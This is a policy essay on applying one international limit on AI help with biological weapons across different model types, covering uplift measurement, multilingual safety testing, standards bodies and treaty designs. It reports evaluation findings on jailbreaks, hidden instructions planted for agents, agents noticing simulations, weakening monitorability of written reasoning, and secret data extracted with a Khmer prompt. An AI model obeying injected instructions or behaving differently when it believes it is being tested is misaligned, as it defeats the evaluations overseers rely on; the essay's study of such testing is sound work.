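Suppose Switzerland, Chile and Kenya agree that no AI system may give an untrained person material help towards a biological weapon. Their inspectors then have to apply this limit to three very different systems: a leading closed model, available only through its developer's servers; an open-weight model; and a small model trained on DNA sequences that can't hold a conversation. The limit can stay the same for all three, but the tests, safeguards and evidence have to differ.

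Before anyone can test for "material help", somebody has to turn it into a number. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, recommends measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. In numbers:

uplift = chance of success with the system − chance of success without it

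In a trial, untrained volunteers could attempt harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, some with the AI system and others with only a search engine and textbooks. If 7% succeed with the system and 5% without it, the uplift is two percentage points. The three countries could, for example, set the limit at three points.

The chance of success without the system, known as the baseline, depends on where the trial takes place. The Forum wants a separate baseline for each language, because people can find more information in some languages than in others. If 1% of Swahili-speaking volunteers succeed using Swahili sources alone and 7% succeed with the system, the uplift is six points. The same system would then pass in English and fail in Swahili. According to the brief, an answer that looks low-risk in one country may also provide real help in another with weak controls on biological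 materials.

The baseline can also rise over time. If it includes every AI system already on the market, testers compare each new system only with the previous ones. Ten releases in a row could each pass by adding only two percentage points to a novice's chance of success, even though together they added twenty. The three countries could avoid this by fixing the baseline at what people can do without any AI. But a new model could then fail for giving help that anyone can already download elsewhere.

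### Three systems under one limit

Testers of a closed model need to examine both the product that customers use, with its filters on, and the underlying model, because filters can fail and thieves can steal weights. The Forum recommends testing them separately so that the developer knows which one to repair. A closed model's developer can also check who its users are, watch for suspicious requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. But the developer can change the product every week, so last month's test result may not apply to the current version.

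None of those protections works once the developer publishes the weights, so testers should examine the most dangerous version that an outsider with plausible resources could make, whether by jailbreaking or by further training. Only safeguards that are hard to undo count, such as leaving hazardous material out of the training data or not publishing the weights. Anyone can repeat the test after publication, which makes the evidence unusually strong, but a bad result then comes too late to prevent the release.

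A novice wouldn't know how to use the DNA model, so it would easily pass a simple trial. But she might ask an ordinary chatbot to operate it for her. A better trial would compare volunteers who have a chatbot with volunteers who have the same chatbot connected to the DNA model, and count the difference as the DNA model's contribution. Counting refusals would be meaningless because the DNA model never refuses anything. Its developers have to rely on restricting access and leaving some data out of its training. Evo 2, an American model of this kind from 2025, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants.

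| | Closed model | Open-weight model | DNA model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Three points of uplift | Three points of uplift | Three points of uplift |
| What to test | The product with filters, and the model without them | The most dangerous version an outsider could make | A chatbot with and without the DNA model |
| Main safeguards | Filters, checks on users, withdrawal | Filtered training data, or no publication | Filtered training data, restricted access |
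| Evidence | Repeated tests by outsiders, usage records | Outside tests before publication | Training data records, tests of skill on the omitted material |

A limit on help for novices does not cover every danger here, because a DNA model might help novices little but help a trained biologist a great deal. The three countries would need another limit for help to trained biologists, since changing the test would not be enough.

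### Rules that fit only one kind of system

Many AI laws decide which models need attention by how much computation went into training them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. For a model like a transformer, a common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of pieces of training data

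The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion pieces of text, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under two thirds of the threshold. The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 was trained on 2.4 trillion letters of DNA, which gives about 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the threshold.

Danger depends on more than scale. An American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, reflected this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Even a separate threshold like this can miss a small model that has learned from a large one's answers by distillation.

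A compute threshold is still a reasonable way to decide which models to examine more closely, since regulators can apply it before training ends, but falling below it is poor evidence that a model is safe. The EU's AI Act partly accounts for this. The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose that risk.

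A duty to monitor a model's written reasoning makes a stronger assumption about design. Many leading models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers search these steps for signs that the model is planning something harmful. This works only while the steps are legible and reflect what the model goes on to do. In September 2026, OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reported reduced monitorability for that model, so the assumption may be becoming less reliable even for the kind of system it was meant for.

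The DNA model doesn't produce such notes. A system that reasoned entirely in numbers, never in words, couldn't comply either. Legislators might still require legible reasoning, because a harmful plan is easier to stop if people can read it, and accept that this rules out some designs. But they should say openly that this is a design rule. If the aim is for developers to be able to detect a harmful plan before the system acts, the law could state that aim and accept written reasoning as one way to meet it.

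### What a performance rule costs

The limit on uplift is a performance rule, so a Kenyan team with a new architecture wouldn't need to ask parliament to amend the law, but somebody has to measure the result. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without the system, and testers want an 80% chance of noticing if the system raises this to 8%. The usual formula for comparing two groups gives more than 1,000 volunteers in each group. Testers would then have to repeat the trial in other languages, and again for the next model. Because of the costs and delays, they often rely on quick tests of knowledge, which Anthropic found inconclusive once its models began to pass them.

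Sometimes no valid test exists for a system, especially if its design is new. Relying temporarily on design and process rules is then a better default than approving or banning the system. Under these rules, the developer filters the training data, limits access to known users and expands it in stages while evaluators work on a test. Approval by default would reward developers for building things that nobody knows how to examine, and a ban by default would allow only systems that resemble today's, leaving little technodiversity. The temporary rules suit a closed system because its developer can reverse each stage. The developer of an open-weight model can limit access only before publication, so the lack of a test is a much stronger reason to wait.

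### One test in ten languages

National AI safety institutes have been trying to find out whether one test can work across countries. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot test of a single model, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes led before the network's first meeting in San Francisco.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and much larger exercise. Institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English and nine other languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent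 crime and jailbreaks. The prompts did not cover biological weapons, so the exercise is evidence about the method of testing, not about the limit in the example above.

Human graders judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Answers in other languages were usually a little less safe than those in English, though English did worse than some of them on privacy. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories.

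The institutes also tested whether an AI model could grade the answers. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice, which the AI judge rated acceptable because of the warning. In Farsi, the judge detected a refusal only if it came at the start, but Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt "no" would seem rude.

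Translation changed the test in unintended ways. Canadian testers graded the Cantonese answers by Canadian law. The copyright in T. S. Eliot's poems had already expired in Canada, so a prompt about misusing "The Waste Land" no longer described an offence. In another case, the testers asked for a ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The AI judge accepted the English version, whose hero was called Caleb, but rejected the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name, on the grounds that it implicitly endorsed illegal weapons.

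A model can also pass a test because it is incompetent. One French prompt told the model to avoid discussing space travel and then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the Moon landing. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, and the answer counted as acceptable. A biological test would have the same weakness. A model that is harmless in Swahili only because it writes Swahili badly could become dangerous when its developer improves its Swahili, even if its knowledge of biology doesn't change.

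Vij and colleagues acknowledge that most languages had few graders and that the results come from one run per language. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises how power was divided in the exercise, which it classes as "extractive collaboration". Singapore ran the models, built the tools and led the analysis, while Kenya graded the Swahili answers and wrote the section about them. The participating institutes discussed the categories of harm together, but if Kenya's testers never have direct access to the model, they can't easily investigate a danger that the organisers didn't think of.

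### Testing agents

The network then tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with two models as agents and another two as judges. Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks this time. The UK led a separate strand on cyberattacks.

The safe response depended on the task. If a user asked for a fake passport, the agent had to refuse. If a user made an innocent request and the agent came across a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger, it had to ignore that instruction. Refusing the whole request counted as a failure. If a request was unclear, the agent could ask a question. Much the same standard applied in all three cases, but a single count of refusals would have mixed them together.

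The agents passed far less often than the chatbots had, averaging 46% for one model and 23% for the other. The models and tasks were different, so this doesn't measure how much riskier agents are. The AI judges also did worse, disagreeing with humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. They were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders. In one task, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

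Translators had to keep names consistent between the task and the software tools the agent was supposed to use. If they translated a name only in the task, the tool could stop working, and the result would provide little evidence about safety. Some agents also recognised that they were in a simulation. One produced a false identity as asked, but advised the user to use such simulations responsibly. It might have behaved differently if it had believed the case was real.

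### Singapore's local testers

Singapore's government agency for digital development, IMDA, tried letting local people decide what a test covers. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 experts in language, culture and society from nine Asian countries looked for stereotypes in the models Claude, Llama, SEA-LION and Aya (from the Canadian company Cohere). Each country chose its own main concerns. India added caste, and South Korea added physical appearance.

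In half a day of testing, participants flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and graders accepted 1,335 of them. A single prompt was enough to produce the biased answer in 86.1% of the accepted cases. Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4% of the accepted cases, which suggests weaker protection than in English, but the participants' fluency explains some of the difference. Participants also wrote different prompts for different models, so nobody can use the results to rank the models.

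Grading was the hardest part. The graders had to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", and some wanted a scale. In one case, the model suggested cities in Bihar to a man from Bihar who was looking for a partner. A participant flagged this as narrow, but the report notes that many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

Biological testing needs fewer judgements of this kind, but it needs the rare people who know both the language and the science. Local testers may find what a translated test would miss. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that, in a later round with 14 countries, a participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract secret data from an app in English. The same app revealed the data immediately in reply to a simple question in Khmer.

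### How a standard can make systems alike

A common test can make models more alike, even when the common limit was meant to allow variety. If a standard required the AI judge that accepted harmful advice after a warning, developers who tuned their models to pass would learn to add warnings. Certified models from Zurich, Santiago and Nairobi would then share the same habit and the same flaw. AI judges also tend to favour models that make mistakes like their own, which would put an unusual model at a disadvantage.

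The Basel Accords, common banking rules that began in 1988, offer a precedent. They require a bank to hold capital, money that can absorb losses, in proportion to the risk of its assets, and they assign a risk level to each kind of asset. Under the original accord, a bank needed $8 of capital for $100 lent to a company, but only $4 for $100 of home loans. Under the simpler method in the 2004 version, it needed $1.60 for $100 of top-rated mortgage securities. Banks in many countries therefore had the same incentive to buy the same kinds of assets.

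The legal scholar Roberta Romano argues in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* that common rules can increase the risk to the whole financial system. A mistake by one country's regulator may do only local damage, but when a rule that everyone follows is mistaken, banks worldwide adopt similar strategies and can fail together. She thinks this contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. She would keep the Basel framework but let countries depart from it and experiment, subject to review by other countries.

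Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, share the worry about similarity and criticise Basel III for ignoring it. But according to the summary in *Appreciating diversity*, they think banks tend to become alike even without regulation, because a government is more likely to rescue banks that fail together and no single bank bears the cost of the danger it adds by copying the others. If that is right, looser rules wouldn't restore variety, and regulators would have to encourage it deliberately.

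Canada is another difficulty for Romano's argument. Its banks also followed Basel, but the common minimum didn't prevent its regulator from adding a stricter cap on total borrowing, and none of the large banks failed in 2008. Poorer countries may have less room to adapt the rules. Beck, Jones and Knaack (2019), in *Mind the gap*, note that a small group of regulators, mostly from rich countries, writes the Basel standards. Many developing countries adopt them unchanged despite substantial costs and risks, partly to protect their reputation.

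AI developers also converge on similar designs without regulatory pressure, so abolishing common standards wouldn't make their systems diverse. Romano's argument applies more to some parts of a standard than to others. Banks could exploit Basel's risk figures, which were estimates of danger, and benchmark scores and compute thresholds are estimates of the same kind. A limit on actual uplift gives developers no reason to prefer a particular design, unless they all have to use the same test to prove compliance.

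### Who should write the tests

Traditional standards bodies are poorly suited to keeping such tests up to date. Roberts and Ziosi report that an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. They argue that these bodies should handle "trailing-edge" issues, on which good practice is already established, and leave "leading-edge" issues to faster organisations, such as AI safety institutes and the benchmarking group MLCommons. For example, ISO might require a developer to test for dangerous abilities and record the results, while a safety institute supplied the current test.

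One option is to replace the traditional standards bodies altogether, as happened with the internet, where newer groups wrote the standards that people adopted. Computers that follow different internet standards can't communicate, so companies had a reason to adopt the same ones. But a company can sell an unsafe model without following any safety standard. Traditional bodies can put pressure on companies to comply because they already have certification schemes and the trust of governments. Speeding up their procedures would weaken the careful search for consensus that earned this trust, and they would still be slower than the institutes.

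Roberts and Ziosi studied fairness in language models, where people disagree about the goal. One of their interviewees said that a standard built on an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain. People disagree less about the goal when it comes to biological weapons, but the same division of labour makes sense there for another reason. A detailed test can contain dangerous information, which a large international committee would struggle to keep secret.

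Speed matters because laws have moved ahead of the standards they depend on. In a panel discussion transcribed in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said that regulation had "made reference to standards that do not yet exist". Etienne Chaponniere of the chip company Qualcomm contrasted AI, where products come out before the standards, with telecoms, where a company can't ship a product until it meets the standard.

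The faster organisations have weaknesses too. The Frontier Model Forum helps design tests that its member companies' models would have to pass. Safety institutes answer to their own governments, and many countries don't have one. ISO gives Kenya the same single vote as every other country, but Roberts and Ziosi heard that members from the Global South often abstain and that large technology companies place experts on several national committees at once. Kenya would probably gain most by concentrating its few experts on the limit and on tests in Swahili, instead of trying to follow every committee.

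### Changing the tests while keeping the limit

Different tests can check the same limit. The institutes in Bern, Santiago and Nairobi might each keep a private set of questions written in local languages. One might also run a trial with volunteers, while another might ask experts to attack the model. Developers would find it harder to train for the tests if they didn't know which ones to expect. Private questions are also less likely to leak into training data. The Forum warns that translating an old English test offers little protection, because a model that has seen the original may have an advantage on the translation.

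Inspectors would have to check the worst result as well as the average. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests in nine languages and 50% in a tenth. Its average is 90.5%, enough to pass a 90% threshold, but an attacker can choose the tenth language. Nobody can test 7,000 languages thoroughly, so the Forum suggests full tests for some, basic tests for others and a minimum level of safety for the rest. For jailbreaks, it suggests testing more languages, since attackers may use a language they barely speak.

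More tests also produce more false alarms, as does requiring approval from several regulators. A single failed test should therefore delay a release and lead to a closer examination, and the system should be banned only if the examination confirms the danger.

Each test also needs an expiry date, though the limit it checks stays in force. If a test were valid for a year, inspectors would have to ask regularly whether it still measured anything, and a developer would have to pass the new version to keep its certificate. A traditional committee would need more than a year to write a replacement, which is another reason to leave the work to institutes. If no new test was ready in time, the old one should remain in use alongside temporary restrictions on access. Otherwise a developer could escape testing by delaying the replacement. Expiry does little for an open-weight model, since copies remain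 available after the certificate lapses. Its testers should allow a margin for better tools that people may combine with it later.

Unusual designs need another option, which engineers call equivalence. American aviation officials can approve an aircraft that does not strictly comply with a rule if other features provide an equivalent level of safety. The developers of the DNA model could skip a test meant for chatbots and offer different evidence: records of what they left out of the training data, proof that the model performs poorly on that material even after further training, and a trial in which it raised a chatbot's score by less than three points. Reviewers would judge whether this evidence showed that the model complied with the same limit.

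A company with good lawyers could turn equivalence into a loophole, so the applicant should have to prove its case, and access should stay restricted until the reviewers decide. The reviewers should publish their reasons, leaving out anything hazardous, so that the next developer of a similar system knows what evidence to bring. If a university has an unusual model but can't afford a trial, a public institute could run one on its behalf and could then reuse the test for similar models.

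## How separate national rules can be made to work together

A certificate from the institute in Nairobi is of little use to a developer if officials in Bern and Santiago ignore it. Those officials could repeat every test, which would be slow and expensive, or the three countries could agree in advance whose results to accept. A more ambitious agreement would also specify how to treat a country that refuses to take part. States can choose from four main arrangements.

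| Arrangement | How it works | Who checks | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central body | One international organisation writes rules for all its members | The organisation's own inspectors | Powerful states stay out, or weaken the rules before joining |
| Mutual recognition | Each country keeps its own rules and accepts the others' tests or certificates | The regulator that the developer applied to | One regulator's mistake spreads to the rest, or a political quarrel ends the deal |
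| Certification of whole jurisdictions | An international body certifies each country's system of regulation, and members limit trade with countries that fail | National regulators check developers, and the international body checks the regulators | Members won't fail a large economy |
| Network of regional rules | Groups of countries coordinate through guidelines, joint research and meetings | Usually each country for itself | Nobody has to comply |

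### The case for and against one central body

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, look for lessons in the history of other treaties. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. The World Trade Organization alone handles most of the rules on world trade, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

The main argument for a central body is that it has more power over states and other institutions. The WTO's rules are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with them. Environmental treaties have no such central body and have sometimes worked against one another. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. States took almost three decades to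 correct this. AI agreements could conflict in a similar way if one rewarded developers for publishing their weights, to promote openness, while another tried to keep dangerous weights private.

A central body also takes less staff time to deal with. Kenya could send its few AI experts to one set of meetings instead of a dozen.

The first argument against a treaty is that it would take too long. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, a treaty that took eleven years would come into force long after the models it was meant to limit had appeared.

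Cihon and colleagues also worry that a central body would be brittle. A company that wanted to bend the rules would need to influence only one institution, and the public failure of a flagship body could discredit better proposals that came later. A fragmented system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. As with the hospital's AI systems, though, that is reassuring only if the parts don't share a weakness. They may well share one here, because a rich company can afford to send lobbyists to every forum.

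The hardest problem is the trade-off between how strict the rules are and how many states will accept them. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States has since left it twice.

Having many institutions also lets states forum shop, taking an issue to whichever institution suits them best. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, moving it from a UN body where developing countries had more influence, eventually to the WTO. But campaigners against landmines also got their treaty by leaving a forum that had stalled.

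Cihon and colleagues conclude that how governance is designed matters more than how centralised it is, and that locking in a bad central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend watching whether existing institutions contradict one another, coordinate, or fill gaps without being told to. Their advice predates ChatGPT, but a few states still have most of the stake in the technology, and companies still know more about it than governments do. They said both conditions make central negotiations difficult.

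Their argument is most compatible with a central body that has a very narrow job. For example, a limit on AI help with biological weapons would require little of most states, so it could be strict without driving many of them away.

### Accepting one another's tests

Civil aviation shows how mutual recognition can work well. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, states accept one another's certificates of airworthiness if the issuing state's requirements meet or exceed the minimum set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). A Swiss aircraft can therefore land in Nairobi without Kenyan engineers first inspecting its design.

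The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on another country's safety approval. Regulators around the world relied heavily on the American approval of the aircraft, and the American regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the American regulator did so two days later. European officials carried out their own review before they let it fly again.

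Mutual recognition saves work because regulators rely on one another's judgement, but it also spreads their mistakes. Regulators in other countries relied on the US certification of the 737 MAX, and they could ground the plane when its faults emerged. They could not withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Recognition can also end for reasons unrelated to safety. Until May 2021, the EU accepted Swiss certificates for medical devices. Wider talks between the two sides then collapsed, and the EU declined to update the recognition agreement. Swiss manufacturers had to meet the EU's requirements for foreign manufacturers, although their devices were no less safe than before.

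Separate deals also multiply quickly. If every pair of countries negotiates its own, n countries need n(n − 1)/2 deals, so ten countries would need 45 and the 28 participants in the Seoul statement would need 378. A shared minimum like ICAO's avoids this because each country has only one set of requirements to meet.

AI has the beginnings of such a system. The EU's AI Act allows testing bodies in other countries to certify products for the European market if the EU has an agreement with their country. This covers high-risk uses of AI, such as medical devices, but not general-purpose models, which the European Commission supervises itself. American and Singaporean officials have mapped their voluntary frameworks for managing AI risk onto each other, so a company can see which steps count under both. This saves paperwork but doesn't commit either country to accept the other's assessments.

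### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions. States would first agree on minimum standards. Each would then write its own laws and license its own developers, and the organisation would audit whether the laws and their enforcement met the standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop selling specialised AI chips to those jurisdictions.

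The American aviation regulator already does something similar by rating how well other countries supervise their airlines. An airline from a country that fails can't add flights to the United States, however careful the airline is. Mexico failed in 2021 and passed again in 2023.

Rules against money laundering are a closer parallel, because they put pressure on a state that had no vote. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of mostly rich countries, judges how well governments police their banks. In 2024 it put Kenya, which is not a member, on its list of countries under closer watch. Foreign banks are more cautious about listed countries, and Kenya amended its laws the following year.

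A made-up example shows when such pressure is enough. Suppose a country's companies save $1 billion a year because its AI rules are lax, and earn $2 billion a year by exporting products that use AI. If members of the scheme buy a share s of those exports, staying outside costs the country $2 billion × s, so it should join once s exceeds half. The first few members therefore put little pressure on other countries, but each new member adds to it, much as each new user added to the pressure to adopt a technology in Arthur's model of competing technologies. If the United States, China and the EU were members, few other countries could afford to stay out, but a scheme without the United States or China would have trouble forcing either of them to join.

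Members may also be unwilling to enforce the rules against a powerful state. The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but members did not agree to put Russia on the blacklist with Iran and North Korea.

Enforcement at the border would be difficult even against a small country. A customs officer can't tell whether a shirt's design or a car's software came from an uncertified model, and model weights cross borders as downloads. Members might also have to defend the import bans under WTO rules, a prospect that has put off environmental negotiators. The Montreal Protocol, an encouraging exception, banned trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and every country eventually joined. But nobody can yet detect the use of a model the way chemists can detect a refrigerant.

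Poor countries have another reason to be wary, since they could fail an audit because they lack inspectors rather than because they want lax rules. A fair scheme would have to pay for some of the inspectors they need.

### What the regional evidence shows

Turobov and colleagues are more hopeful about loose regional networks. Their report presents the African Union, ASEAN, APEC and the G20 as a third path for a "global majority" that rejects the choice between American and Chinese leadership. They put this majority's share of the world's economy at 62%.

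The 62% figure is APEC's share alone, and APEC includes both the United States and China. Together those two produce more than 40% of the world's output, so they account for most of APEC's share, even though the report is meant to look beyond their rivalry.

The evidence is 72 documents from APEC, 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20, all from 2015 to 2024. Some are detailed strategies and others are press releases. The researchers used a language model to help with the first sorting, then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. This is a reasonable way to learn what governments say they care about, but it can't show whether chatbots became less biased or less willing to help criminals.

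The report states that "accountability outcomes converge" on bias, but its evidence is a set of promises, and nobody measured bias before and after the rules took effect. The African Union adopted its AI strategy only in 2024, so it was too early to expect results, but without them the report can't support its claim that regional rules outperform universal ones. A better test would run the same evaluations in a region before and after it adopts a rule, and compare the change with that in a region without the rule.

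Different rules also don't always serve the same goal. The African Union wants control over African data, while APEC wants data to move freely to support trade. Both aims suit the countries that chose them, but a company sending patients' records from Nairobi to Singapore needs a specific agreement about those records.

The report is more convincing about help for states that want to comply but lack staff. It argues that training and support from neighbours can take the place of enforcement, and a Kenyan regulator might well gain more from a visiting engineer than from the threat of a fine. Such help won't sway a government that has the staff and chooses not to comply. ASEAN's members take part in American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once, which helps them avoid depending on any one supplier of technology or rules.

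Regional bodies can also carry out inspections. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina, which had both run secretive nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. None of the four networks has a comparable inspection system for AI.

### The rules in force at the end of 2026

The EU has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on their developers. It can demand documents, test a model itself, ask for access to the source code, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties apply to American and Chinese developers who supply the EU. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

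Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice. Meta refused to sign it, but the Act's duties still bind Meta.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, are further behind. EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were late with the technical standards companies need. ISO's management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is already available, but certification under it covers how a company organises its work and sets no limit on what a model may do.

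Switzerland has signed the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which is a binding treaty. But the convention lets each state decide how to deal with private companies, and it doesn't apply to national security. It also sets no threshold that a Swiss negotiator could use for a ban on AI help with weapons.

The network of AI safety institutes has shown that countries can run tests together. Kenya was one of its ten founding members, but China, Switzerland and Chile were not. The network can publish findings about a model but can't stop its release. In late 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name, and it now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science.

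The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise evidence about civilian AI and don't prescribe policy. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. That same month, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The declaration is voluntary, which roughly fits the trade-off between breadth and depth.

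China prefers a body that is open to everyone. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Asked in November 2026 about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common property of humanity and criticised closed, exclusive groups, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). China is also making agreements with individual countries. That month it set up a dialogue with Australia on AI safety, governance and applications, as 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見* reports.

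The American government has mostly relied on companies' promises. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. President Trump said in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A central body with American membership is therefore very unlikely while he is in office.

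### The dialogue between the United States and China

Trump has nevertheless agreed to discuss AI risks with China. He and President Xi Jinping announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" at their September summit in Washington, and the White House said the dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Chinese and US teams had already held a first round of talks days earlier, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid, in-depth and constructive.

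The presidents also agreed on a separate channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The announcement gave no starting date for it. It also did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger for using the channel to be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Before anyone can use it, he says, both governments have to make their own companies report serious incidents, agree on a threshold and find technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, suggests a threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

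Some domestic reporting rules already exist. California's SB 53, for example, requires leading developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. That is far too slow for a channel meant to stop a crisis. If an American AI agent disabled a hospital in Shanghai, a warning within the hour might persuade Chinese officials that it was an accident, but the same message two weeks later would look like an excuse.

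Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary and leader of the American side, said on 10 November that he also expected the dialogue to cover good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing would be the most useful part of the dialogue for a common safety standard, because two countries that tested for the same dangers in similar ways could compare results without a shared law.

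Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but according to VOA, none of the written statements released after the talks included this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without saying what they would be or when they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the talks (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

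The presidents therefore discussed AI before the deadline, but a summit isn't a working session of the dialogue. The two governments had confirmed 27 November for a working session, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. That was three days before the deadline, but a confirmed date is evidence that they planned to meet, not that the teams met or agreed on anything.

Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the September summit's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, VOA reports. He still sees value in talks that help each side understand the risks, and this seems right. A channel for reporting incidents needs very little trust, because each side gains from hearing about an accident even if it suspects the other of hiding much.

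### What an inspector would need to see

A promise about military AI is very hard to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding. The two governments also haven't decided what counts as a major military action. An inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether a person has to approve its attacks, and engineers can change the software after the inspection. Records of real decisions would be better evidence, but no army would show them to a rival.

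A limit on what a civilian model can do is easier to check, though still difficult. Nuclear safeguards are a starting point. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare a country's records of nuclear material with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. They count eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so they know roughly how large a discrepancy matters.

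The system's worst failure was in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme before 1991 while the IAEA inspected only the sites it had declared. The agency later introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to sign it. States can also leave the system. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

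For inspectors, the closest thing AI has to plutonium is the chips used to train models, since training a leading model takes so many of them. An inspector could start with a list of who bought the chips and where they are. A model's weights are harder to track because anyone with a copy can make another in minutes without removing the original.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how an inspector could check what a developer's chips had been doing. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of every large training run, including the data and settings, and would have to match the fingerprints to these records. The inspector could rerun short stretches of training to check that the records were genuine.

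She wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and its owner uses 1,000 of them, or 1%, for a secret training run. If the inspector picks 300 chips at random, the chance that she includes at least one of the 1,000 is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

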